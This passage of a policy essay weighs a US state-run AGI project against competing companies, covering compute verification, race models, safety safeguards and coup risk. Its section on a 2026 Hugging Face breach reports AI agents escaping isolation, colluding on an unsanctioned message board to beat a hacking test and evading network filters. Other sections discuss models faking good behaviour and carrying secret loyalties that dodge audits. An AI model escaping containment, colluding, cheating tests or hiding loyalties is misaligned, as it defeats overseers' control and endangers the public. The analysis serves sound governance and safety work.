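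The usual objection to an agreement is that China would sign it and then carry on in secret. Chinese officials presumably say the same about the United States. No treaty can rule this out, so a treaty would have to make a secret project slow enough, and likely enough to be discovered, that the other side could respond in time.

Compute is the obvious thing to monitor. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, which is why Aguirre thinks governments could verify limits through the existing supply chain. He would also build security features into the chips themselves, like those in modern phones. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit set out how inspectors might check what chips had been doing:

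1. Governments keep a register of advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that they know who owns each one.
2. Each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
3. The developer keeps a full record of every large training run, including the data and saved copies of the model.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, match the fingerprints to the records, and repeat short stretches of the training to make sure that the records are honest.

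Inspectors can check a surprisingly small sample of chips. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and is secretly using 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss all 10,000 is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. A government could not rely on those odds for long, provided that the chips recorded their work accurately and the inspectors could go everywhere. Both governments would probably want to keep inspectors out of military data centres, and a treaty that allowed this exemption would have a major loophole.

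Unregistered chips are a worse problem, since no sample would include them. Suppose China hid chips amounting to 7 per cent of its advanced compute, the share that the Institute for Progress expected to come from smuggling. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, then after about two and a half years the hidden chips could do as much as all of China's advanced compute could at the start. A halt would probably slow algorithmic progress too, because far fewer people would be working on it openly. Even so, a fixed cap would become less effective every year, and governments would have to keep lowering it. Enforcement with gaps this large could gain some years, but probably not the decades that Barnett and Scher think may be necessary.

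Their list of open questions for researchers includes how to monitor known compute and which compute would need monitoring after a halt began.

China's recent record on trade gives some idea of how it might treat such an agreement. AsiaOne reports that China was on track to meet its pledge to buy American soybeans in 2026 but had delivered only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said the Chinese had learned not to fulfil a promise all at once and would "do it step by step". A treaty could work in the same way, with each country registering or shutting down some of its data centres only after the other had done so. But farm goods can be counted as they arrive in port, so the Americans know exactly how far short China has fallen. They would need the chip register and the inspectors to check China's compliance with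 an AI treaty as precisely.

Export controls make it harder in the long run to keep track of China's chips. While China depends on foreign chips, foreign governments and manufacturers can count them fairly well. Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Trump made much the same point after Shenzhen, when he said that if Americans would not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". Once Chinese companies make their own, nobody could keep a complete register without inspectors inside Chinese chip factories, and Beijing would have to agree to let them in.

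## Could a government build AGI better than the companies can?

Even if Beijing did nothing to stop it, an American government project would have to outdo the companies already trying to build AGI. The government would probably struggle to outspend them and find it harder to hire. But it could combine rival companies' chips to train a single model, build where a company would wait years for permission, and keep funding the work after private investors had given up. These powers would matter most if AGI is close and researchers already know how to build it.

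### Why the bomb and the Moon landing worked

President Roosevelt gave final approval for an atomic bomb in December 1942, and the Manhattan Project tested one in July 1945. Congress agreed to fund Apollo in 1961, and the first astronauts landed on the Moon eight years later. Historians usually estimate that the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and Apollo about 400,000, most of them through contractors.

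The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares these successes with the energy research the government funded after the 1973 oil crisis. It gives costs in 2008 dollars.

| Programme | Years | Total cost | Share of US GDP in peak year | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–46 | $22 billion | 0.4% | Build an atomic bomb |
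| Apollo | 1960–73 | $98 billion | 0.4% | Land Americans on the Moon and bring them back |
| Energy research | 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 0.1% | Varied, profitable and cleaner sources of energy |

Energy research cost almost as much as the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined, but most people consider it less successful. It had several aims, which sometimes conflicted, while the other two programmes each had a single aim that was easy to verify. The government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rockets, so they didn't have to be profitable, but new energy technology had to sell commercially. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which supported energy projects too risky for private industry, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew its support.

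AGI falls somewhere in between. The armed forces would want it whether or not it made money, but most of the demand for AI comes from private customers. Since definitions of AGI differ so much, the managers of a national project might not agree on when they had finished.

The bomb also required more than a clear aim. Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that if the United States had started in 1932, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935, even spending 40 per cent of GDP. The basic physics was too immature for anyone to know what to spend the money on. By 1942 scientists had divided the task into smaller problems, such as enriching uranium and shaping the explosive charges, that separate teams could work on at the same time. Apollo's engineers likewise already understood the physics of getting to the Moon and mostly had to build and test the machines.

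Levin and Maas call this stage the "runway", when researchers have made the main discoveries and more money speeds up progress. They describe three possibilities for AGI. The field may not have reached the runway yet, which they considered most likely in 2020. It may already be there, if making existing kinds of model larger is enough to reach AGI. Or there may be no runway, because the last step is a single unpredictable discovery that costs almost nothing to apply.

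The 2020 paper "Roadmap to a Roadmap" treated investors' behaviour as a clue to whether anyone had a convincing plan for AGI. At the time, no AI laboratory had secured funding of even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could have afforded it, so presumably nobody had such a plan. By that test, the field now looks much closer to having one. This is awkward for supporters of a state project, because if a convincing plan exists, the companies are already following it, and if none exists, a crash programme would waste most of its money. The test is also weaker than it was, because investors may be paying for useful products that fall well short of AGI.

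### Two earlier attempts at intelligent computers

Japan's trade ministry began its Fifth Generation project in 1982, with a ten-year plan and engineers on loan from rival manufacturers. The ministry wanted computers that could reason, hold a conversation and translate. From the start, the project was committed to logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer deduces the answers, and to building special machines to run it. The engineers built working machines, but hardly anybody bought them. The usual explanation is that ordinary commercial processors improved so fast that the special machines lost their advantage, and few programmers outside the project wanted to use its language.

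The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan. Levin and Maas say the programme spent about $100 million a year for ten years in pursuit of what people would now call AGI. DARPA planned a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle could eventually follow a road, but shadows caused it to make mistakes.

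Levin and Maas think DARPA mistakenly believed it knew enough to reach AGI through a large, well-funded project, when it barely understood what AGI would require. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote the standard account of the programme, put more weight on its management. The plan depended on chips, computers and AI software all advancing together, and successive managers had different ideas about how to connect them. Both explanations are plausible, though better management almost certainly would not have produced AGI, even if it could have produced a better vehicle.

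These failures show that officials can commit to the wrong technical approach and take years to find out, but they don't show that a government project would fail now. Officials in the 1980s had nothing like today's models to build on, and both programmes were tiny next to the Manhattan Project. Levin and Maas add that even if nine government attempts came too early, the tenth could still succeed.

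### What a Manhattan Project would cost today

In 2020 Levin and Maas calculated that 0.4 per cent of US GDP would pay for a programme of about $80 billion a year. The economy has grown a good deal since. The St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment* put GDP at an annual rate of $32.48 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), GDP in current dollars then grew at an annual rate of 6.2 per cent, or about 1.5 per cent over the quarter. So a year of peak Manhattan or Apollo spending would now cost about

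$32.48 trillion × 1.015 × 0.004 = $132 billion.

The second-quarter figure predates a revision in September, but even a 1 per cent revision would change the result by little more than $1 billion.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, by the Financial Times's count after their first-quarter results. That is about five and a half times the scale of the wartime effort. The comparison overstates the companies' lead, because their figure is worldwide and includes spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But spending just 18 per cent of the money on AI in the United States would match the wartime effort. Levin and Maas thought the private sector could not afford a programme on this scale, but within six years it could.

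Government money could still make a difference, because a national project could spend all of it on one aim. The companies' $725 billion is divided among four competitors, and many of the chips it buys will run existing models for customers instead of training new ones. Levin and Maas suggest, very roughly, that a Manhattan-scale effort should have 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. If the largest private AGI effort spent $50 billion a year (an invented figure), a project ten times larger would cost $500 billion a year, or about 1.5 per cent of GDP, nearly four times the share that the Manhattan Project took. The United States could afford this, but Congress would probably approve it only in something like a war.

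It would also be a bad time for a government to start buying. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, while data centres squeezed out home building. A national project would compete for the same chips, electricians and building sites. Priority orders could get it supplied first, but it would then mostly be taking chips from American companies. Until the factories expanded, the country would have little more compute than before, so the project would have to make better use of it than the companies do.

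### What only a state can do

A government could pool compute that rival companies would never share voluntarily. Suppose four companies have equal amounts and the government combines them, giving one project four times as much as any company had. At the tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Aschenbrenner estimated, a single company would need about seven months to grow fourfold. Pooling would therefore bring the next model forward by about seven months, roughly the lag Epoch AI found between Chinese and American models. The government could do this only once, and seven months is probably the most the project could gain, since chips in distant data centres are hard to use together and customers would lose their service if the project took every chip.

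The state also has an advantage in securing electricity. A company can wait years for a grid connection and permission to build. The federal government could put data centres and power stations on its own land, where local planning rules mostly don't apply, and Congress could exempt them from environmental review. Possible sites include the Energy Department's laboratories, which already host the government's Genesis Mission for AI in science. But the project would still need gas turbines and transformers, and faster permits would not speed up their manufacture.

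A state can also accept losses that would ruin a company. According to the Congressional Research Service, the army first expected the Manhattan Project to cost about $148 million up to 1944. By 1946 it had cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much. This was partly because nobody knew whether uranium or plutonium would be easier to produce in quantity, so the government built plants for both. AI companies lose a great deal of money too, but their investors expect to get it back. If investors lost confidence before anyone had built AGI, a government could carry on, possibly long after it should have stopped.

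The Manhattan Project kept secrets poorly, considering how much power the government had to enforce secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote that congressional leaders gave it what amounted to a blank cheque while they "remained completely in the dark". Yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union from inside the Los Alamos laboratory. A modern project would have better counterintelligence than a company could arrange for itself, but its model weights would be much easier to copy than a plutonium plant.

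### Finding people to do it

Most federal salaries stop at roughly $200,000 a year, while Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. The government can get round its pay limits by using contractors, whose staff are not on federal pay scales. The University of California ran Los Alamos under contract during the war, and contractors still run most of the national laboratories. A project that worked through the companies, as the commission proposed, could leave researchers on their existing pay, though taxpayers might object to funding hundred-million-dollar contracts.

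Security clearance normally requires US citizenship, so it would keep out many foreign researchers. The government was more flexible during the Second World War. Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project, was an Italian citizen until 1944. The equivalent today would be letting Chinese citizens work on the most secret American project, and Congress seems very unlikely to agree to that.

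Government purchasing could also be slow. In 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It chose Microsoft in 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. This process took longer than the Manhattan Project took to get from final approval to a working bomb. Congress can waive many of the rules that allow such delays, and the commission's plan asked for broad contracting authority. But a losing company with billions of dollars at stake would still look for grounds to sue.

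A project might also outlast the term of the president who started it, and a later president could cancel it. Apollo survived several changes of president, but the Synthetic Fuels Corporation was shut down under Reagan. The risk is greater for a project without an agreed end point, because a new administration can always decide that it has gone far enough or that the last president was wrong to start it.

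Researchers would also have to want to join, because a government can take over a company's chips but can't easily force its researchers to have good ideas. Many of the scientists at Los Alamos were refugees from fascism who feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left in 1944 after he learned that Germany was not close to building one. AI researchers may not fear China in the same way, especially those who were born there. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. An openly military AGI project would probably face similar resistance unless most researchers came to believe that the emergency was real.

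### What competition is worth

Adam Thierer argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that state control would destroy the process that produces good ideas. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, published the paper in June. Thierer describes competition as a way of discovering what works, because companies try different technologies and business models and the bad ones fail. If the government owned AI companies, officials would have to decide which of them deserved support and which technical solutions to develop. He thinks government shareholdings carry the same danger as outright ownership. He would instead deal with worries about AI through broad taxes and general regulations.

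Japan's Fifth Generation project is a good example of what Thierer fears. A ministry chose logic programming for the whole national effort, and ordinary commercial processors outperformed the project's special machines. But Thierer's argument is weaker against non-voting shareholdings, which leave technical choices to the company.

The best answer to him is that governments can fund a variety of approaches too. The Manhattan Project paid for two ways of making a bomb because it could not tell which would work. Private AI companies have mostly built ever larger models of a similar kind, since investors prefer to fund whatever seems to be working. When neural networks were out of fashion in 2004, a publicly funded Canadian research institute supported Geoffrey Hinton and others who were still working on them, and today's models descend from that work. Governments can therefore help discovery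 by funding ideas that companies neglect. However, this supports research grants, or several competing public projects, much more than it supports merging everyone into one project.

Whether a merger would speed up progress depends on how long the project has to run. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year when companies compete, but only sixfold without competition because fewer people are trying out new algorithms. The pooled project starts with 4 units of compute to a single company's 1. After two years it is still ahead of where that company would have been, by 144 units to 100, but after three it is behind, by 864 to 1,000. The sixfold figure is invented, but any lasting slowdown would eventually cancel the advantage of pooling. A government that was confident of reaching AGI within two years could therefore gain speed by taking over, but if AGI was ten years away, it would do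 better to leave the companies competing.

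## Would one state-run project be safer than competing companies?

A merged project that built AGI seven months sooner would be no improvement if it then lost control of it. Supporters think a merged project could be safer as well as faster, because it would have no American rival, whereas competing companies have a reason to skimp on precautions. They are probably right about the companies' incentives. But a project set up to beat China would still be in a race, and most of the precautions proposed for it would also work for private developers.

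### What a single project could do better

A company that holds back a model for two months of testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A government that ran all American frontier development could draw up one list of dangerous abilities that would halt the work, and no domestic competitor could profit by ignoring it.

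A single project would also have fewer sites to guard, and it would be easier to stop than five companies each waiting to see whether the others would stop.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition could lead teams to cut corners on safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

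A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains s × e × ε/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

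s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams and extra enmity both make the winner less careful. A higher µ makes it more careful, because a team gains little from cutting corners when differences in skill are large.

The more the teams know, the more dangerous the race usually becomes. With µ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
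|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners. When all capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and takes only as much care as its lead allows. When e is 1, its level of safety equals its lead, up to complete safety. The mutual surveillance that MAIM requires could therefore make a close race more reckless, although Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

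Extra teams can occasionally reduce the danger. When µ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

The model supports an American merger less than it seems to, because China would still be competing. Suppose there are five American companies and one Chinese developer, and none knows any team's capability, even its own. Set µ at 1 and enmity, e, at 0.25, since commercial rivals don't usually regard each other's success as a catastrophe. The chance of disaster is then 33 per cent. Merging the American companies leaves two teams, and if enmity stays the same, the chance of disaster falls to zero. But if each government comes to see the other's victory as no better than a disaster,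 e rises to 1 and the chance of disaster rises to 50 per cent. On these invented numbers, the merger increases the danger once e passes 0.75.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume a team that takes every precaution is completely safe. In their model, a lone team has no reason to skip any, so it never fails. But nobody knows which precautions would be enough for an AI more capable than people, so even a project in no hurry could fail.

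### Five risks or one

If five companies run independent projects, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that all five avoid one is 0.95 to the power of 5, or about 77 per cent. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 23 per cent. A single state project is safer only if its own risk is below that, so it could be four times as dangerous as any one company, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and still be safer than the five together.

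However, the companies' risks are not independent. They train similar models in similar ways and hire each other's researchers, so one mistaken belief about how to control AI could cause all of them to fail. If they could only succeed or fail together, the chance of a disaster would be 5 per cent, and a single project would be safer only if its own risk were lower than that. In a more realistic, intermediate case, suppose there is a 3 per cent chance of a flaw that would cause all five to fail, and the rest of each company's 5 per cent risk is independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 13 per cent.

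The threshold of 23 per cent falls to about 18 if a Chinese project also starts with a 5 per cent risk and fear of an American merger makes its developers hurry, doubling that risk. Nobody has a reliable estimate for any of these figures, but the calculation shows that supporters of a merger need to establish that the state project's own risk would be low enough.

### Urgency, secrecy and military aims

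Barnett and Scher doubt that a single state-run project would be safer. They rate the danger of losing control just as high under a US national project as under lightly regulated companies, so centralisation would not reduce the risk that worries them most. They expect the project to use AI to automate its own research, which would leave little time to notice problems. A sufficiently advanced model might also fake good behaviour so convincingly that its developers wouldn't know they had failed.

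They list seven ways in which the project could fail, roughly in the order it would meet them:

1. China overtakes it.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or hostile states.
3. War breaks out, or rivals sabotage the work.
4. It runs out of compute, or existing methods stop producing better models.
5. It builds AI with goals that nobody intended.
6. Its AI gives it no decisive advantage, perhaps because nuclear deterrence still holds.
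7. Someone uses the AI to seize power, or politics prevents the government from using it well.

If these seven dangers were independent and the project had an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each, it would have about a one in five chance of avoiding them all. In practice they overlap, and not all of them would be catastrophic, but Barnett and Scher think any one would prevent the project from achieving its goals.

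*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, is less pessimistic about AI itself but also doubtful about a merger. Forethought expects a single project to reduce racing among American developers, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and may win customers by being more reliable.

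A single state-run project could either lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling compute might lengthen it and leave time to slow down later, as Aschenbrenner hoped. But China might merge its own developers in response, and bureaucracy could slow the American project. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause, even if it had time to spare.

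Bad intelligence about rivals' progress could make a project rush even more. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that false estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious than it should have been. She would therefore keep the analysts who track China strictly separate from the people building AGI, because the builders might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster.

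Secrecy would mean fewer people could notice a mistake. Outside researchers could not test the models, and staff who wanted to raise the alarm would have uncertain legal protection. US law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

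Military aims might not always raise the risk of losing control of AI. Barnett and Scher suggest that a project seeking one strategic capability could keep its models less intelligent than a project that seeks superintelligence first and decides what to do with it later. A narrow weapons programme could therefore be safer in that respect. It would still frighten China, and an armed force under pressure might deploy a model before anyone understood its faults.

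Forethought concludes, very tentatively, that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of the power it would give to whoever controlled the project. That judgement depends partly on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control is below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thought the chance was 50 per cent, and that centralisation would halve it, could reasonably accept a greater danger from concentrated power.

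Forethought thinks the number of projects matters less than how well they are run. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could build their own models but be required to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. Amodei's proposed blocking power is close to this second option.

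### Guarding the weights

Security seems to be the strongest argument for a merger. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and the government's best protection. But Forethought points out that some weaknesses grow with a project's total size. Spies could try to recruit any employee or break into any building, so a project larger than all the companies combined could be easier to penetrate.

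A single project would also attract more determined thieves, perhaps before its defences were ready, because everything worth stealing would be in one place. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to do more to keep model weights from terrorists and minor states, which would find the project too hard to steal from, than from China, which would try harder. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not secure several companies equally well, though it admits it has no special expertise in this.

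The project would also have to protect itself against its own models. Barnett and Scher treat a model with unintended goals as an insider threat, like a disloyal employee. It might copy its weights to an outside machine. It could also do damage from inside the project by manipulating researchers or interfering with the work they give it, which guards and background checks would not prevent.

### Safeguards for a state project

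Hastings-Woodhouse sets out seven safeguards, including the expert board and the technicians' power to pause a run. She designed them for a single state-run project, but none of them strictly needs one.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Could it work with several companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical teams quickly tell leaders, auditors and risk monitors about dangerous abilities | Yes, if the law required it |
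| Emergency pauses | Technicians can stop a run briefly, and longer halts need senior approval | Yes, but a company that paused alone could fall behind |
| Expert board | Independent specialists approve each stage of development | Yes, as a licensing body |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Yes |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | Analysts follow rivals and prepare for theft, threats of war or an attempted coup | Yes, as ordinary government work |
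| Verification research | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a treaty | Yes, as she would keep it outside the project |
| Limits on automated research | The board restricts how much AI may speed up AI research | Yes, if every company faced the same limit |

Some details show how hard this would be to run. A technician who suspected a model was manipulating its overseers would contact a designated senior colleague, who would carry out the pause. That colleague would have no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The technician might have to write a justification within the hour, and the board and a senior official would be told of a credible threat a few hours later.

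Uniform rules would improve on those the companies had chosen for themselves. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025, OpenAI's policy was to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities whenever effective compute doubled, while Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, the companies would repeat their tests about every four, seven and nine months respectively.

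The most demanding safeguard is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The US nuclear regulator, for example, expects reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. The board would not let the AI project move to its next stage without a safety case.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that obeyed her rules would probably have to stop, possibly for a long time, and she thinks it should be ready to do so. Her design is most likely to fail at this point, because a government afraid of losing to China would have to wait for a scientific discovery that might take decades. The board would be harder to overrule than a company's safety team because its authority would come from Congress,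 but Congress could change the law.

Automated research would make the board's job even harder. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review the work. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit development to a pace that human reviewers could match, but a government in a race would then give up much of the advantage it hoped to gain.

### The Hugging Face breach

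In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got round controls meant to isolate them from the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

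An outside investigation by METR, a research institute that tests AI models, found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. Earlier accounts had suggested that only one or two were involved. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, trying to work out how to get past a hacking test.

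The attack on Hugging Face is damning evidence about OpenAI's supervision of its own models. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, but the company says it did not find that they were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

Outside scrutiny was also limited. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days in total at OpenAI's premises. They studied what the agents did and why, but did not assess the company's safeguards. METR says OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. However, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed some information.

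OpenAI slowed down afterwards. It announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, as the Press Trust of India reported, an agent in another training run got past network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. So a company can stop, even with competitors close behind. But OpenAI stopped only after its agents had escaped, it decided for itself when to start again, and another agent escaped within weeks.

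The technology site The Decoder reports that Anthropic's agents also escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, including how training produced the behaviour. That would go further than audits that a company can decline.

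A state laboratory might not have prevented the breach, so the breach doesn't show that the government should take over. The laboratory would probably employ many of the same people and train its models in much the same way. It would also need to test the models' hacking skills with some safeguards off, and would have more interest than a company in making those skills as strong as possible. Failures across the industry suggest that developers share a weakness in how they train and contain agents. Merging five projects into one would not remove that weakness, and the more the companies' failures have a common cause, the less a merger would help.

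A state laboratory might keep its test machines physically disconnected from all outside networks, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends for the project's training sites. That would be a much stronger barrier than software controls, but a regulator could require it of companies too. A secret project would have had more power to hide the breach. Hugging Face was free to tell the public what had happened, and OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. If the agents had belonged to a classified military programme, officials might have called both the disclosure and the investigation a threat to national security.

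### A public programme that avoids AGI

Aguirre wants the government to fund a large programme for AI that people can control, instead of trying to build AGI more safely than the companies. He calls this an Apollo project and contrasts it with a "reckless" Manhattan Project. He thinks a Manhattan Project would do little to bring AGI closer, because companies are already investing about as much money and talent as they can. It would mainly lead China to copy it, alarm Russia and make it harder for countries to agree on limits.

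His programme has four parts. The government would develop the chip security features that his ban on AGI relies on, along with the systems needed to manage compute. It would pay for research on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a given property, such as a working off switch. A national effort would use AI to rewrite existing software to be provably secure. The Energy Department and the main federal research funders would run the fourth part, investment in AI for science.

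Formal verification is especially relevant to the Hugging Face breach, in which agents exploited vulnerabilities in the systems around them. Secure software would make such attacks harder no matter who built the agents, including a Chinese laboratory not subject to American rules.

Aguirre would give up AGI but not powerful AI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, so specialised tools can be very useful with far less computation than frontier models. He accepts that his limits on computation would look like nationalising it, since the government would have a lot of control over how people used their chips. He thinks this is much safer than merging the state with the AI companies, because the state would control the means of building AGI without having AGI itself.

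The boundary would be hard to enforce. Aguirre concedes that a very capable general model may be easy to turn into an autonomous one, even if its developers meant it only to answer questions. Mathematical proof might eventually help, but so far it works only for fairly short programs and simple properties. His programme would probably produce secure chips and software long before a frontier model that anyone could prove was under control.

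## Who would hold the power that state-controlled AGI gives?

Even if researchers could prove an AGI was under control, it would matter a great deal who controlled it. In a state-run project, a president and a few officials could direct a system able to do much of the government's work. The unelected heads of AI companies could abuse such a system too, but they don't command an army. This concentration of power is the main reason Forethought leans against a single Western project.

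### Why rulers need other people

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow and wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. Their officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. All rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, so they have to avoid giving orders that too many people would refuse.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, worry that AI would weaken this check on US presidents. An official may refuse an illegal order because the law protects her job if she refuses, because a later president might prosecute her if she obeys, or because she thinks the order is wrong. An AI system has none of these reasons unless someone builds them in. It also won't go to the newspapers. Americans learned about the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at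 Abu Ghraib in Iraq because insiders spoke up.

Some of this could happen before AGI. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that presidents have never fully controlled the executive branch, mainly because nobody can supervise nearly 3 million employees. AI could supervise them. Developers could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and posts, and agencies could use it to check every memo against what the president would probably want, even on subjects he had never thought about. In 2025 DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used a Meta model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation, and the same technique would work on all their other messages.

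An obedient bureaucracy has advantages, since voters expect officials to carry out an elected president's lawful policies. An official who stalls may be defending the law or just her own opinions. But a government that replaced her with an AI system built to obey would also lose the refusals that defend the law.

AGI would probably replace soldiers last. It does intellectual work, so it could replace analysts and prosecutors years before robots could hold a city. Until then, a would-be dictator would still need troops, who might refuse orders as they did in Moscow. But he would need fewer people for cyberattacks or air power. Rozenshtein mentions an AI-controlled F-16 that has already flown mock dogfights against human pilots.

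### Loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three things that could help a small group seize power: AI systems openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable models.

A state project would make it more likely that the model is openly loyal to the president, because the president would command both the people who trained it and the agencies that used it. A separate company can refuse to supply a model for some purposes, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, but the head of a state laboratory would have to refuse her own boss.

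Someone with access to training could also give a model a secret loyalty. The model would behave properly in tests and daily work, and favour whoever it was loyal to only when it mattered. If it helped to train later models, it could pass the loyalty on. State security would make this harder for a foreign spy, but not for the project's own leaders. Forethought points out that a single project would also leave fewer independent experts able to expose those leaders. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models built with secret loyalties and found that outside audits mostly missed them, while checks of the training data worked much better. The leaders of a secret project would decide who could see that data.

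Exclusive access lets a few people use far better AI than anyone else has. Companies limit this advantage unintentionally, because they have to release good models to keep their customers. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a company that holds a model back for two months gives its insiders a model with about 1.5 times the effective compute of the best public one. A state project with no domestic competitors could hold a model back for a year, and its insiders would then have a model with ten times the effective compute of the best public one.

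Nobody has attempted such a coup, so there are no past cases to estimate the risk from. Forethought thinks centralisation might concentrate power enormously or only a little, depending on how the government designed the project and how much power a few companies would have gained without it.

### A president or a chief executive

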